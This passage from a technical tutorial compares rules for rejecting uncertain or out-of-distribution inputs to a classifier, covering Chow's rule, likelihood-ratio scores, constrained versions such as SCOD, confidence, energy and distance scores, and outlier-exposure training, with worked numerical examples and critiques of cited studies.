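The threshold is 0.3, so the combined rule rejects C and D. These are also the two cells where the last column is smaller than the one before it. Chow's rule compares r alone with 0.3 and rejects only C. A rule that uses only the ratio rejects when 0.25·w exceeds 0.3, which is true only of D.

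| Rule | Cells rejected | Total cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | none | 0.2772 |
| Chow's rule | C | 0.2392 |
| Likelihood ratio alone | D | 0.1472 |
| Combined rule | C and D | 0.1092 |

Most of the cost remains under Chow's rule because f is rarely wrong about known inputs in D, so the rule accepts D, where 70% of the unknown inputs fall. No threshold on r can separate B from D, since r is 0.05 in both. Changing the threshold can therefore lower the cost only to 0.1432, by rejecting B, C and D.

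The ratio alone could have done better with a different threshold. C has the second-highest ratio, so rejecting when w exceeds 0.6 gives the same decisions as the combined rule. But this match is a coincidence of the numbers in the example. Suppose that 6% of the unknown inputs move from C to B, so that the ratio becomes 0.69 in B and 0.27 in C. Rejecting C and D is still best, with a total of 0.1212, but a threshold on w cannot reject C without also rejecting B, so the lowest total the ratio alone can achieve is 0.1432.

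The decisions also depend on π. As unknown inputs become more common, the odds rise in every cell and more cells become worth rejecting.

| Cell | Worth rejecting when π exceeds |
|---|---|
| C | 0 (always) |
| D | 0.018 |
| B | 0.33 |
| A | 0.86 |

C is worth rejecting even with no unknown inputs, because its conditional error of 0.45 exceeds the rejection penalty of 0.3. D becomes worth rejecting before 2% of inputs are unknown. B is worth rejecting when 0.05 + 0.51·π/(1 − π) > 0.3, which happens once π passes about 0.33, even though f labels 95% of the known inputs there correctly. When π is above 0.86, the system should reject everything.

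A user with a rough idea of π may therefore still choose the right detector. Any guess between 0.018 and 0.33 leads to rejecting C and D. If the true value is 0.4, that detector has an expected loss of 0.1319 per input, compared with 0.1124 for one that also rejects B.

### Replacing costs with limits

It can be hard to express the harm of a wrong diagnosis and an hour of a specialist's time in the same unit. An alternative is to limit how often one outcome happens and minimise the rest.

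The simplest versions have no unknown inputs and use the selective risk, which is the error rate of f on the known inputs that g accepts. One can minimise the selective risk at a given known-acceptance rate, or maximise the known-acceptance rate at a given selective risk. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc and colleagues prove that a threshold on r(x), as in Chow's rule, solves both problems. The threshold can be higher than the target selective risk, because the target applies only to the average over accepted inputs. Suppose that the selective risk in the four-cell example must not exceed 0.05. Accepting A, B and D gives 0.034, so the detector can also accept 22.5% of the inputs from C before the average reaches 0.05. The inputs from C have a conditional error of 0.45, nine times the target.

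When some inputs are unknown, one might limit any of several quantities. The 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues minimises the selective risk subject to a minimum known-acceptance rate and a maximum unknown-acceptance rate. A second version of the problem in that paper replaces the limit on the unknown-acceptance rate with a minimum precision, which is the share of accepted inputs that are known. Narasimhan and colleagues set a rejection budget, which is the maximum share of all inputs that the detector may reject.

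All of these versions lead to a score of the form r(x) + μ·w(x), with a constant μ and a threshold λ that depend on the version. This is because every quantity involved is built from three totals over the accepted inputs: the share of known inputs, the share of unknown inputs, and the share of known inputs that f mislabels. Each total is a sum over x. Lagrange's method, which is standard for such problems, replaces each limit with a penalty per unit of the limited quantity, set high enough that the detector with the lowest total penalty just meets the limit. That turns the problem back into one of minimising a total penalty, and the comparison at each x proceeds as before.

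If we plot each input as a point, with w(x) on one axis and r(x) on the other, the optimal detector accepts the points below a straight line. The costs or limits determine only the slope and position of that line.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study a version in which the slope has an explicit formula. The title stands for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. The user chooses a minimum known-acceptance rate a and a weight α, and the detector minimises

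(1 − α)·(selective risk) + α·(unknown-acceptance rate).

The formula takes two steps to derive. First, suppose that a detector accepts more than the share a of known inputs. Turn a random fraction of its acceptances into rejections, the same fraction everywhere, until the rate is exactly a. The selective risk stays the same, since easy and hard inputs drop out in proportion, and the unknown-acceptance rate falls. So it is enough to consider detectors that accept exactly a. Second, the selective risk is then the share of known inputs that g accepts and f mislabels, divided by the constant a. Multiplying the whole objective by a/(1 − α) leaves the sum of r(x) + μ·w(x) over the accepted known inputs, each weighted by p_in(x), with

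μ = α·a / (1 − α).

The best detector accepts the inputs with the lowest scores until it has accepted the share a. This rule does not involve the unknown share π, and given the score, setting the threshold requires only known inputs.

The first step also applies when there are limits on both acceptance rates. In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues wrongly argue that thinning out the acceptances lowers the selective risk, and conclude that every optimal detector with some errors meets the minimum known-acceptance rate exactly. Thinning shrinks the numerator and denominator of the selective risk by the same factor, which leaves it unchanged. It follows only that at least one optimal detector meets the minimum exactly, but this is enough to establish the form of the score.

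### What the user has to supply

| Version | The user chooses | Requires π |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | the cost of each mistake | yes |
| Limits on both acceptance rates | a minimum for known inputs, a maximum for unknown ones | no |
| One limit and a weight | a minimum for known inputs, the weight α | no |
| Precision and recall | a minimum precision, a minimum known-acceptance rate ("recall") | yes |
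| Rejection budget | a maximum share rejected, the relative cost of accepting an unknown | yes |

Setting limits on both acceptance rates suits a user who can't estimate π, but it may be impossible to meet both limits. In the four-cell example, no detector accepts 95% of known inputs and fewer than 30% of unknown ones. Franc and colleagues recommend checking first which combinations of the two rates are attainable.

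In an example of this version, the inputs are single numbers. Three known classes are spread around −1, 1 and 3, while the unknown inputs cluster tightly around 3. The detector has to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. The selective risk is 15.7% with the likelihood ratio alone and 13.3% with the best μ. A detector that uses r alone cannot meet the limits, because f has fairly high confidence near 3, which makes r low where the unknown inputs are.

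Precision depends on how common unknown inputs are. In the same illustration, where π is 0.25, Franc and colleagues also require a precision of at least 90%, with the same known-acceptance rate of 70%. This allows an unknown-acceptance rate of up to about 23%, slightly looser than the earlier limit of 20%, so the lowest selective risk drops to 12.9%. If π rose to 0.5, the same precision would require an unknown-acceptance rate below 8%.

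A rejection budget is natural when a limited number of people have to examine the rejected inputs. However, rejected unknown inputs also count towards the budget. With a budget of 20% and an unknown share of 30%, the detector has to accept at least a third of the unknown inputs even if it can recognise all of them. The budget can even reverse the role of the likelihood ratio. For example, if π is 0.5 and the objective gives a weight of 0.8 to the share of known inputs accepted with a wrong label and 0.2 to the share of unknown inputs accepted, then rejecting an input that is certainly known and has r above 0.25 lowers the objective more per unit of budget than rejecting one that is certainly unknown. If the budget is small enough, μ becomes negative. Few users would want this, so checking the weights before adopting a budget is worthwhile.

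In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prefer the version with one limit and a weight, because π is usually unknown and often changes over time. They tested its formula for μ on photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, using photographs from 980 other categories as unknowns. They estimated r from the softmax outputs and learned w from examples of the unknown classes, which a real user would rarely have. With α = 0.5, the objective averaged over all minimum known-acceptance rates was 17.5% using r alone, 14.1% using w alone and 6.1% using both.

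Franc and colleagues also compared the sum with SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis that multiplies functions of the two scores. SIRC reached 13.2% with its recommended settings. But when they tuned both methods on the test data, SIRC fell to 6.6% and the sum to 5.9%, and SIRC did slightly better on another set of unknowns. Much of the practical benefit therefore seems to come from using both scores and weighting them well, and less from adding them instead of multiplying.

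### Ties

An input is a tie when its score exactly equals the threshold. In the version with costs, accepting and rejecting a tie have the same cost, so a detector can always accept ties and still be optimal.

With limits, how the detector treats inputs with tied scores can affect the objective. In the version with one limit and a weight, suppose α = 0.5 and the minimum known-acceptance rate is 0.9. The formula gives μ = 0.9, and the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.06, 0.51, 1.05 and 12.65. Accepting A and B covers 80% of known inputs. The detector must accept another 10%, but C holds 15%, so it should accept each input in C with probability 2/3. This gives an objective of 0.173. The best detector that makes no random choices accepts all of C and has an objective of 0.199.

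In this version, a single acceptance probability for all ties is enough. It may not be enough when both acceptance rates are limited, because tied inputs can have different values of r and w, and meeting both limits may require accepting some of them more often than others. If there are finitely many possible inputs, linear programming finds the right probabilities.

Ties occur mostly in small examples. When the score varies continuously, as it does for photographs, the probability of a tie is normally zero, so a detector without randomness is optimal. Few users would accept a random detector anyway, because it could label a photograph one day and reject the same photograph the next.

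### The rule depends on P_out

Every version of the rule contains w(x), which in turn contains p_out(x). Limits on the acceptance rates remove the need to know π, but the rule still requires P_out, which is normally unknown too.

Which of the four cells the best detector rejects depends on how the unknown inputs are distributed among them. If the known inputs stay the same but B and D exchange their shares of the unknown inputs, 70% of unknown inputs fall in B and 18% in D. The scores of B, C and D are then 0.55, 0.62 and 0.95, and the best detector rejects all three.

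| Cells rejected | Cost with most unknowns in D | Cost with most unknowns in B |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.1092 | 0.2132 |
| B, C and D | 0.1432 | 0.1432 |

We cannot learn which column applies from labelled examples of the known classes, since P_in and r are the same in both. Rejecting B as well is the cautious choice, but its loss is about a third higher than necessary if most unknown inputs are in D. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the distributions, no training procedure that uses only known-class examples is guaranteed to come close to the optimal pair, however many examples it has.

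The softmax outputs already provide an estimate of r(x), but estimating w(x) requires either an assumption about where unknown inputs fall or a sample that contains some of them.

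## Building the score from known classes only

A developer often has a trained classifier f but no examples of unknown inputs, so they can't estimate the likelihood ratio w(x) directly. The usual solution is to compute a score from f's outputs or internal features. Each such score amounts to an assumption about P_out, even if that assumption is unstated.

The simplest assumption is that unknown inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. In the four-cell example, P_out then puts 0.25 in each cell. With π = 0.2 and the same costs as before, the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.16, 0.23, 0.87 and 1.30, so a threshold of 0.3 rejects C and D. This is also the best decision for the true P_out, even though the true P_out is far from uniform. But if B and D exchange their shares of the unknown inputs, as in the earlier comparison, the same detector wrongly accepts B.

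### Three scores and what they assume

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, or confidence. Subtracting it from 1 makes higher values favour rejection:

s_MSP(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score for detecting both misclassified and OOD inputs, after observing that both tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified ones. The score is clearly justified for detecting misclassified inputs because it estimates r(x). To detect OOD inputs, it must also stand in for w(x), which works only if unknown inputs fall mainly where the known classes are hard to tell apart. This assumption fails in cell D, where most of the unknown inputs fall but f is rarely wrong about known ones.

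The energy score uses the logits before softmax normalises them:

s_energy(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x)).

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes rejecting an input when its energy is high. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same softmax outputs, with a confidence of 0.67. But their energies are −2.41 and −7.41, so the second input is scored as much more likely to be known.

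The argument for energy is that it measures density. Suppose we read exp(zₖ(x))/Z as the joint density of the input x and the class k, where Z is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Adding up over the classes gives a density for x, and taking logarithms gives

−log p(x) = s_energy(x) + log Z.

Computing Z for images is infeasible, but *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that ranking inputs does not require it, because log Z is the same for every input. If the model's density matches p_in, energy ranks inputs exactly as w(x) would for a constant p_out. Confidence does not give the same ranking. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, shows that the logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit plus the energy. If two inputs have the same largest logit, the one with the higher model density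 therefore gets the lower confidence.

The weak point of the energy score is that it need not match p_in, the density of known inputs. If we add a number c(x), which can be any function of the input x, to all K logits of a trained network, the softmax outputs and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, but the energy changes by −c(x). Two networks with identical predictions could therefore rank inputs by energy in opposite orders. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes agreement between energy and p_in as the ideal case, but ordinary training does not enforce it. When energy works well, the reason must be the network's architecture and the way training proceeds, because the loss does not depend on c(x).

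The negative of the maximum logit differs from the energy by at most log K, so the two usually give similar rankings.

The third score measures distance. Let φ(x) be the features of x, meaning the list of numbers that the last hidden layer of the network computes for it, and let x₍ₘ₎ be the training example with the m-th closest features. Then

s_NN(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₘ₎)‖.

A ball around φ(x) that just reaches the m-th neighbour contains m of the n training examples, so the density there is roughly m/n divided by the volume of the ball. A longer distance means a larger ball and a lower density, so nearest-neighbour distance is also a proxy for 1/p_in, with the density measured in feature space. A common alternative is to fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and use the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from φ(x) to the nearest class mean, relative to the spread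 in that direction.

| Score | Part of the optimal rule | What it assumes about unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | r(x) | they fall where known classes are hard to tell apart |
| Energy | w(x), through 1/p_in(x) | they spread evenly over the input space |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | w(x), through 1/p_in in feature space | they spread evenly over the feature space |

The meaning of "evenly" depends on the representation, as does the volume of open space. Changing the scale alters p_in but not the ratio w.

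Even a perfect estimate of p_in can be a poor detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which known inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs are numbers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A density threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs accepts everything from −1.96 to 1.96, which includes 48% of the unknown ones. The likelihood ratio of unknown to known rises with x, so the best detector that accepts 95% of known inputs accepts everything below 1.64, which includes only 36% of the unknown ones. The density threshold does worse because half of the known inputs it rejects are below −1.96, where there are hardly any unknown inputs.

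Li and colleagues found the same tension in a real network. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariances towards the identity matrix. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

### Why confidence can fail

The softmax outputs describe an input on the supposition that it belongs to a known class. Write u(x) for the probability that an input at x is unknown, and vₖ(x) for the probability that it belongs to known class k. These K + 1 numbers sum to 1. The softmax outputs at best estimate

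qₖ(x) = vₖ(x) / (1 − u(x)),

and dividing by 1 − u(x) removes the information that a detector needs. For example, consider two inputs to a classifier with two known classes.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Unknown | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second input | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The first input almost certainly belongs to a known class and the second probably doesn't, but any confidence threshold that rejects the second also rejects the first. The second input gets high confidence because class 1 is far more probable than class 2, even though neither is likely.

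If only detection matters, the best rule rejects when u(x) exceeds some constant t. Narasimhan and colleagues rewrite this in terms of confidence. Since the largest qₖ is the largest vₖ divided by 1 − u(x), the rule rejects when

maxₖ qₖ(x) > maxₖ vₖ(x) / (1 − t).

So the best rule rejects an input when confidence is above a threshold, which Narasimhan and colleagues call the exact opposite of the usual practice. With t = 0.5, the thresholds for the two inputs are 0.90 and 0.38, so the rule accepts the first and rejects the second. But the threshold differs from input to input and depends on how likely the input is to be unknown, so the contrast with usual practice is slightly weaker than it sounds. Simply rejecting the most confident inputs would be no better founded than the usual rule.

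In the example with equally probable known classes, a confidence threshold can only accept everything or reject everything, and the resulting loss can be several times higher than necessary. Suppose there are four known classes, so confidence is 0.25 everywhere, and inputs come from two regions. The first region receives 80% of inputs, of which 5% are unknown. The second receives the other 20%, of which 90% are unknown. Only detection mistakes count, with a loss of 0.3 for rejecting a known input and 1 for accepting an unknown one. The average loss per input is then 0.22 for accepting everything, 0.234 for rejecting everything, and 0.046 for accepting the first region and rejecting the second.

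The optimal threshold on u(x) here is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Narasimhan and colleagues give a formula for this example that contains only the two costs. Their costs multiply the detector's separate error rates on known and unknown inputs, so the formula is correct only when half of all inputs are unknown. Their general result includes the proportion of inputs that are unknown.

There is also a proof that, for some class probabilities, no confidence threshold makes all the same decisions as the best detector. Every score that uses only known classes, including the maximum logit, can also fail because it contains no information about P_out. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real unknown inputs resemble the cases where these scores fail.

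### Unknown inputs that resemble a known class

The most worrying candidates are unknown classes that look very much like a known one, such as a new variant of a familiar aircraft. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, argue that a confident wrong label does more harm than a hesitant one, because people often review only the low-confidence cases. They therefore measure the share of high-confidence unknown inputs that the detector accepts:

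HC-FKAR = (unknown inputs with confidence ≥ 0.9 that g accepts) / (all unknown inputs with confidence ≥ 0.9).

The abbreviation stands for high-confidence false known acceptance rate. The paper's own detector, EGUR-A, starts from the label that f predicts for x and runs four checks on it. The features of x should be close to training examples of that class, closer than to those of any other class, mostly among neighbours of that class, and clearly nearer to its mean than to the next nearest class mean. The lowest of the four results determines a "local risk", so a good result on one check cannot compensate for failing another. EGUR-A then takes a weighted average of the local risk and a residual, which measures how far the features lie from a subspace fitted to the known classes. It chooses the weight using known inputs only.

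The tests used a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network. The known classes were 100 bird species, 50 aircraft variants or 500 ImageNet categories, with similar classes as unknowns. For a fair comparison, Chen, Xiao and Fang set the thresholds so that all detectors rejected the same share of known inputs. Each cell in the next table shows HC-FKAR, followed by the ordinary unknown-acceptance rate in brackets, both in per cent. ViM is an earlier score that combines the logits with a residual.

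| Known classes | Known inputs rejected | Confidence | Energy | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1 | 26.1 (9.7) | 33.3 (14.7) | 24.6 (12.9) | 19.8 (11.6) |
| Aircraft | 69.8 | 32.6 (11.6) | 46.6 (18.5) | 9.7 (7.8) | 7.1 (8.8) |
| ImageNet | 23.8 | 84.7 (24.1) | 44.1 (13.9) | 36.0 (11.6) | 33.6 (12.7) |

With the ImageNet classes, a confidence threshold accepts 85% of the unknown inputs that f labels with high confidence. This is partly because HC-FKAR selects unknown inputs by their confidence, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 or lower would accept all of them. The ordinary unknown-acceptance rate is a more neutral comparison, and EGUR-A never has the lowest rate. Plain confidence has a lower rate on birds, and ViM has a lower rate on aircraft and ImageNet.

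The four checks also contribute less than they appear to in the table: they greatly improve the result on birds but make no real difference on aircraft or ImageNet. Using the residual alone, at the same rejection rates, gives an HC-FKAR of 33.8% on birds, 7.0% on aircraft and 32.3% on ImageNet. EGUR-A still computes one number per input and compares it with a threshold, although Chen, Xiao and Fang present it as an alternative to thresholding a score. All the detectors reject or mislabel many known inputs. On aircraft, EGUR-A accepts and correctly labels only 27% of them.

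Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Meets Unknown* that methods based on distances to clusters or class prototypes work poorly when unknown inputs land in dense regions of known features. They add random noise to the network's weights and measure how much the outputs change, but when classes overlap, the values for known and unknown inputs overlap too. They use two more classifiers to separate the difficult cases. They also tune the system on validation data that include examples of the unknown classes, which a developer with data from only the known classes does not have.

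### Combining two scores

Since the optimal score is a sum, an obvious remedy is to add a score that is good at finding mislabelled inputs to one that is good at finding unknown ones:

s(x) = s_r(x) + μ·s_w(x).

Franc and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with confidence as s_r and either nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) or ViM as s_w. In half of the experiment, the known classes came from CIFAR-10 and the unknown inputs came from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) or MNIST (handwritten digits). In the other half, the known classes came from MNIST. They required every detector to accept at least 80% of known inputs and compared the selective risks. They also reported the AUROC, the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher score than a random known one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

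| Score, with CIFAR-10 as known | Selective risk | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.676% | 0.871 |
| KNN | 0.665% | 0.896 |
| ViM | 1.232% | 0.872 |
| KNN + confidence | 0.652% | 0.896 |
| ViM + confidence | 0.676% | 0.879 |

Adding confidence to KNN avoids only about one error in every 7,700 accepted images. This gain is also partly guaranteed, because setting μ to zero gives confidence alone and a very large μ gives KNN alone, so the best μ can't do worse than either on the data used to choose it. Franc and colleagues choose μ using labelled unknown inputs, and they choose it separately for each measure, so a single detector may not achieve both figures in the same row.

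The selective risks are little help in judging how the methods handle unknown inputs. Franc and colleagues set the maximum unknown-acceptance rate at the highest rate any compared method reached, so that all would qualify. The limit therefore had little effect, and each score's selective risk is nearly identical whichever dataset supplied the unknowns. Their claim that the combinations beat the other methods on every measure is also too strong. With MNIST as the known data and pictures of clothing as the unknown data, a single score called ReAct has an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.976 for the better combination.

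Later tests gave mixed results. Li and colleagues added confidence to the Mahalanobis distance after putting both on the same scale. When the unknowns were photographs of textures, the sum beat both components for some networks. It had no clear advantage when the unknowns were photographs of plants and animals, or images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000. Chen, Xiao and Fang combined confidence with the residual and obtained an HC-FKAR of 23.3% on birds, better than either component alone. On aircraft, the combination obtained 20.7%, far worse than the residual alone at 7.0%.

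The theory predicts that the sum lowers the total cost, which includes wrong labels on known inputs, but neither of these tests measures that cost. If only detection matters, the best score is w(x) alone, so adding r(x) can raise the AUROC only by making up for a bad estimate of w(x). The ImageNet experiment in *SCOD* measured a combined objective and showed a large gain, but its estimate of w(x) used examples of the unknown classes.

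Without such examples, there is no principled way to choose μ. The formulas for μ apply to the likelihood ratio, but a nearest-neighbour distance has arbitrary units. Doubling all the features would double the distance and require halving μ.

### The dispute over a classifier's features

All of these scores depend on a network trained only to tell the known classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that this training does not teach the network what distinguishes known inputs from unknown ones, so better scores cannot fix the problem. They trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. But when they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as unknown, its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs.

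To find out how much information the features of larger networks contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both known and unknown inputs, then tested it on new inputs. Ordinary detectors don't have access to such training data. With ImageNet-OOD as the unknowns, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score, even with features from the largest DINOv2 network. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might extract more information from the same features.

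A second source of error is that the features contain the relevant information but the score doesn't isolate it. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of unknowns. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that were best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and for plants and animals. Choosing the right directions requires information about P_out, just as w(x) does.

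Confidence and other logit-based scores also did poorly, accepting over 60% of unknown inputs on average across 14 networks at thresholds that accepted 95% of known inputs. One reason is that many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which lowers the network's confidence even though they are clearly in-distribution. Collecting more known examples does not fix this. With more training data, methods that measure uncertainty about the network's weights even got worse at detecting unknown inputs, because that uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, whether or not unknown classes exist.

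*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on the other side. It compared classifiers' accuracy on known classes with their AUROC for detecting unknown ones. On the standard small benchmarks, the correlation was 0.95. For a range of networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were less similar. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) likewise found an almost linear relationship between accuracy and detection performance for four network designs and three detectors on CIFAR-10.

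Vaze and colleagues applied this correlation by improving an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied versions of the training images and other standard techniques, then using its maximum logit as the score. This beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks. With the same improvements, the leading specialised method was hardly any better than the improved ordinary classifier.

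Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the results. Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities, so they expect a network with a lower test error to be better calibrated, and its low confidence to be a better sign of an unknown class. But calibration concerns only inputs from P_in, so if dogs are an unknown class, a perfectly calibrated classifier can still be confident every time it mistakes one for a cat.

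The two sets of results are compatible. More accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors, but this correlation doesn't show how good the best of them are. Li and colleagues agree that larger networks and training on more classes usually help, but object that the improvement is slow and leaves a large gap. Detection also depends on more than accuracy. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) raised AUROC by one to two percentage points over the method of Vaze and colleagues, at about the same accuracy, on birds, cars and aircraft.

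Better features can also make a classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes. When Chen, Xiao and Fang replaced ResNet-50 features with DINOv2 features on the aircraft data, the share of known inputs that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%. The HC-FKAR of a confidence threshold also rose, from 48% to 87%. They did not hold the share of rejected known inputs constant, so part of the increase may come from a looser threshold.

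Some of the apparent failures come from mistakes in the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used benchmark included a class from the training set among its unknowns. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper otherwise supports Li and colleagues, since it finds a similar gap on other data between detectors built using examples of unknown inputs and those built without them.

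The remedy depends on which of the two errors is larger. If the features do not separate a dog from a cat, the developer needs to train the network on more classes or start from a large pre-trained one. That pre-training may have included the supposedly unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues found a pre-trained network that was better at detection than its accuracy would predict, and its pre-training had included categories from the unknown set. If the features do separate the two but the score gives those features too little weight, more training on known classes may not help, and the developer then needs some information about which unknown inputs to expect.

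## Training the detector with examples of unknowns

A developer who has some unknown-class inputs, or a plausible substitute for them, can estimate R_out, the risk on unknown inputs, from a sample. With J such examples, x̃₁ to x̃_J, usually called outliers, the empirical version is

R̂_out(h) = (1/J) Σⱼ ℓ(h(x̃ⱼ), K + 1).

ERM can then minimise (1 − α)·R̂_in + α·R̂_out, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies to this weighted average. If the detector is chosen independently of the outliers, 1,000 of them are enough to estimate its unknown-acceptance rate to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

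This guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the outliers, which may not be P_out. In the four-cell example, the detector that rejects C and D accepts 20% of unknown inputs. If B and D swap their shares of the unknown inputs, it accepts 72%. No number of outliers from the original distribution would reveal this increase.

### Three losses and what they estimate

Training again replaces the count of mistakes with cross-entropy. Let c be the total weight of the outliers in the loss, relative to that of the known examples. At an input x, the outliers' share of the weight is

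u(x) = c·w(x) / (1 + c·w(x)).

If c equals π/(1 − π), this is the probability that an input at x is unknown. As before, qₖ(x) is the probability of class k given that the input is known.

The most direct method labels every outlier K + 1 and trains one softmax with K + 1 outputs. This is ordinary cross-entropy with an extra class, so the minimiser outputs the class probabilities in the combined data, which are (1 − u)·qₖ for each known class and u for the unknown label.

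Another method keeps the K-class softmax, trains it on known examples only, and adds a separate output d(x) with a two-class loss. The expected value of that extra loss at x is

p_in(x)·log(1 + exp(−d)) + c·p_out(x)·log(1 + exp(d)).

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives exp(−d) = c·w(x). The separate output therefore estimates the likelihood ratio up to a known constant, while the softmax still estimates qₖ.

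Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds no output. It trains the K-class softmax to give every class a probability of 1/K on outliers. An outlier then acts like K examples, one per class, each with a weight of 1/K. The expected loss at x is

−Σₖ [p_in(x)·qₖ(x) + c·p_out(x)/K]·log pₖ(x),

which is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the brackets, so pₖ = (1 − u)·qₖ + u/K. The same amount is added to every class, so the predicted label does not change.

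*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives these results and shows that the resulting scores can rank inputs differently. The two inputs from the earlier discussion of confidence illustrate this.

| | Known classes | Unknown | Largest known output, K + 1 softmax | Confidence, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Second input | 0.19, 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

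Even a perfectly trained outlier-exposure network assigns higher confidence to the second input, which is probably unknown. With two classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.50, so an ambiguous known input can never receive higher confidence than an unknown one. The problem mostly disappears when there are many classes. With 98 more classes of negligible probability, the confidence would be about 0.45 for the first input and 0.20 for the second.

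Suppose a detector accepts x when the largest known output is at least T. Rearranging the formulas above shows that it rejects when

r(x) + T·c·w(x) > 1 − T, with a K + 1 softmax,

r(x) + (T − 1/K)·c·w(x) > 1 − T, with outlier exposure.

Both have the form of the optimal rule. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats the dependence on r(x) as a bias, which is correct only if wrong labels on known inputs don't matter. A developer can set T from the penalty for rejecting a known input and then choose c to give w(x) the right weight. In the four-cell example, T is 0.7, and c should be 0.36 for the K + 1 softmax or 0.42 for outlier exposure with ten classes.

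### Taking the largest of K + 1 outputs

Without the threshold, the classifier returns whichever of the K + 1 labels has the largest output. With c = π/(1 − π), this is the Bayes classifier for K + 1 classes, so it assigns a loss of 1 to rejecting a known input, whatever the real loss is.

In cell C, the outputs are 0.47 for the best known label and 0.14 for "unknown", with the remaining 0.39 on other known labels. The largest output belongs to a known class, so the system accepts C. It rejects only D, and the total cost is 0.1472 instead of 0.1092. The network does not need retraining, because the score

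(1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)) / (1 − p_{K+1}(x)), with k from 1 to K,

equals r plus the odds that x is unknown. In C it is 0.62, well above the correct threshold of 0.3.

Narasimhan and colleagues instead build the costs into training. They use each known example twice, once with its own label and once with the label K + 1 and a weight of 1 − c_RK. Outliers get the label K + 1 with a weight of (c_LU − c_RU)·π/(1 − π), or 0.25 in the example. In C, the highest-scoring known label then has a relative weight of 0.55 and "unknown" has 0.70 + 0.17 = 0.87, so taking the largest output correctly rejects the input. If c_RK is 1, the second copy has no weight, which leaves the plain K + 1 loss. The disadvantage is that changing the costs requires retraining the network, whereas with a separate estimate of w only the final formula changes.

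### How much the choice of loss matters

These derivations describe the best possible function, which a real network only approximates. Narasimhan and colleagues bound the error for the separate loss when known examples and outliers have equal weight. If the average two-class loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the estimated probability that an input is known is off by at most 0.1 on average. Likewise, if the classifier's average loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the error in its class probabilities, summed over classes, is at most 0.2 on average.

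In tests with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known data, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that the methods performed similarly when trained identically. A known-versus-outlier detector was competitive when it shared its features with a classifier. Detectors trained without class labels did worse despite having the same minimiser, so the labels evidently help a network learn useful features.

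Training on outliers also improves the energy score if the loss includes a term that pushes energy below one level on known inputs and above another on outliers. With this term, the minimiser ranks inputs exactly as u(x) does.

### Collected and synthetic outliers

Outlier exposure typically uses a large and varied collection of natural images. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* that this collection may not resemble the unknown inputs the detector receives in use, and that someone has to remove any images of known classes from it.

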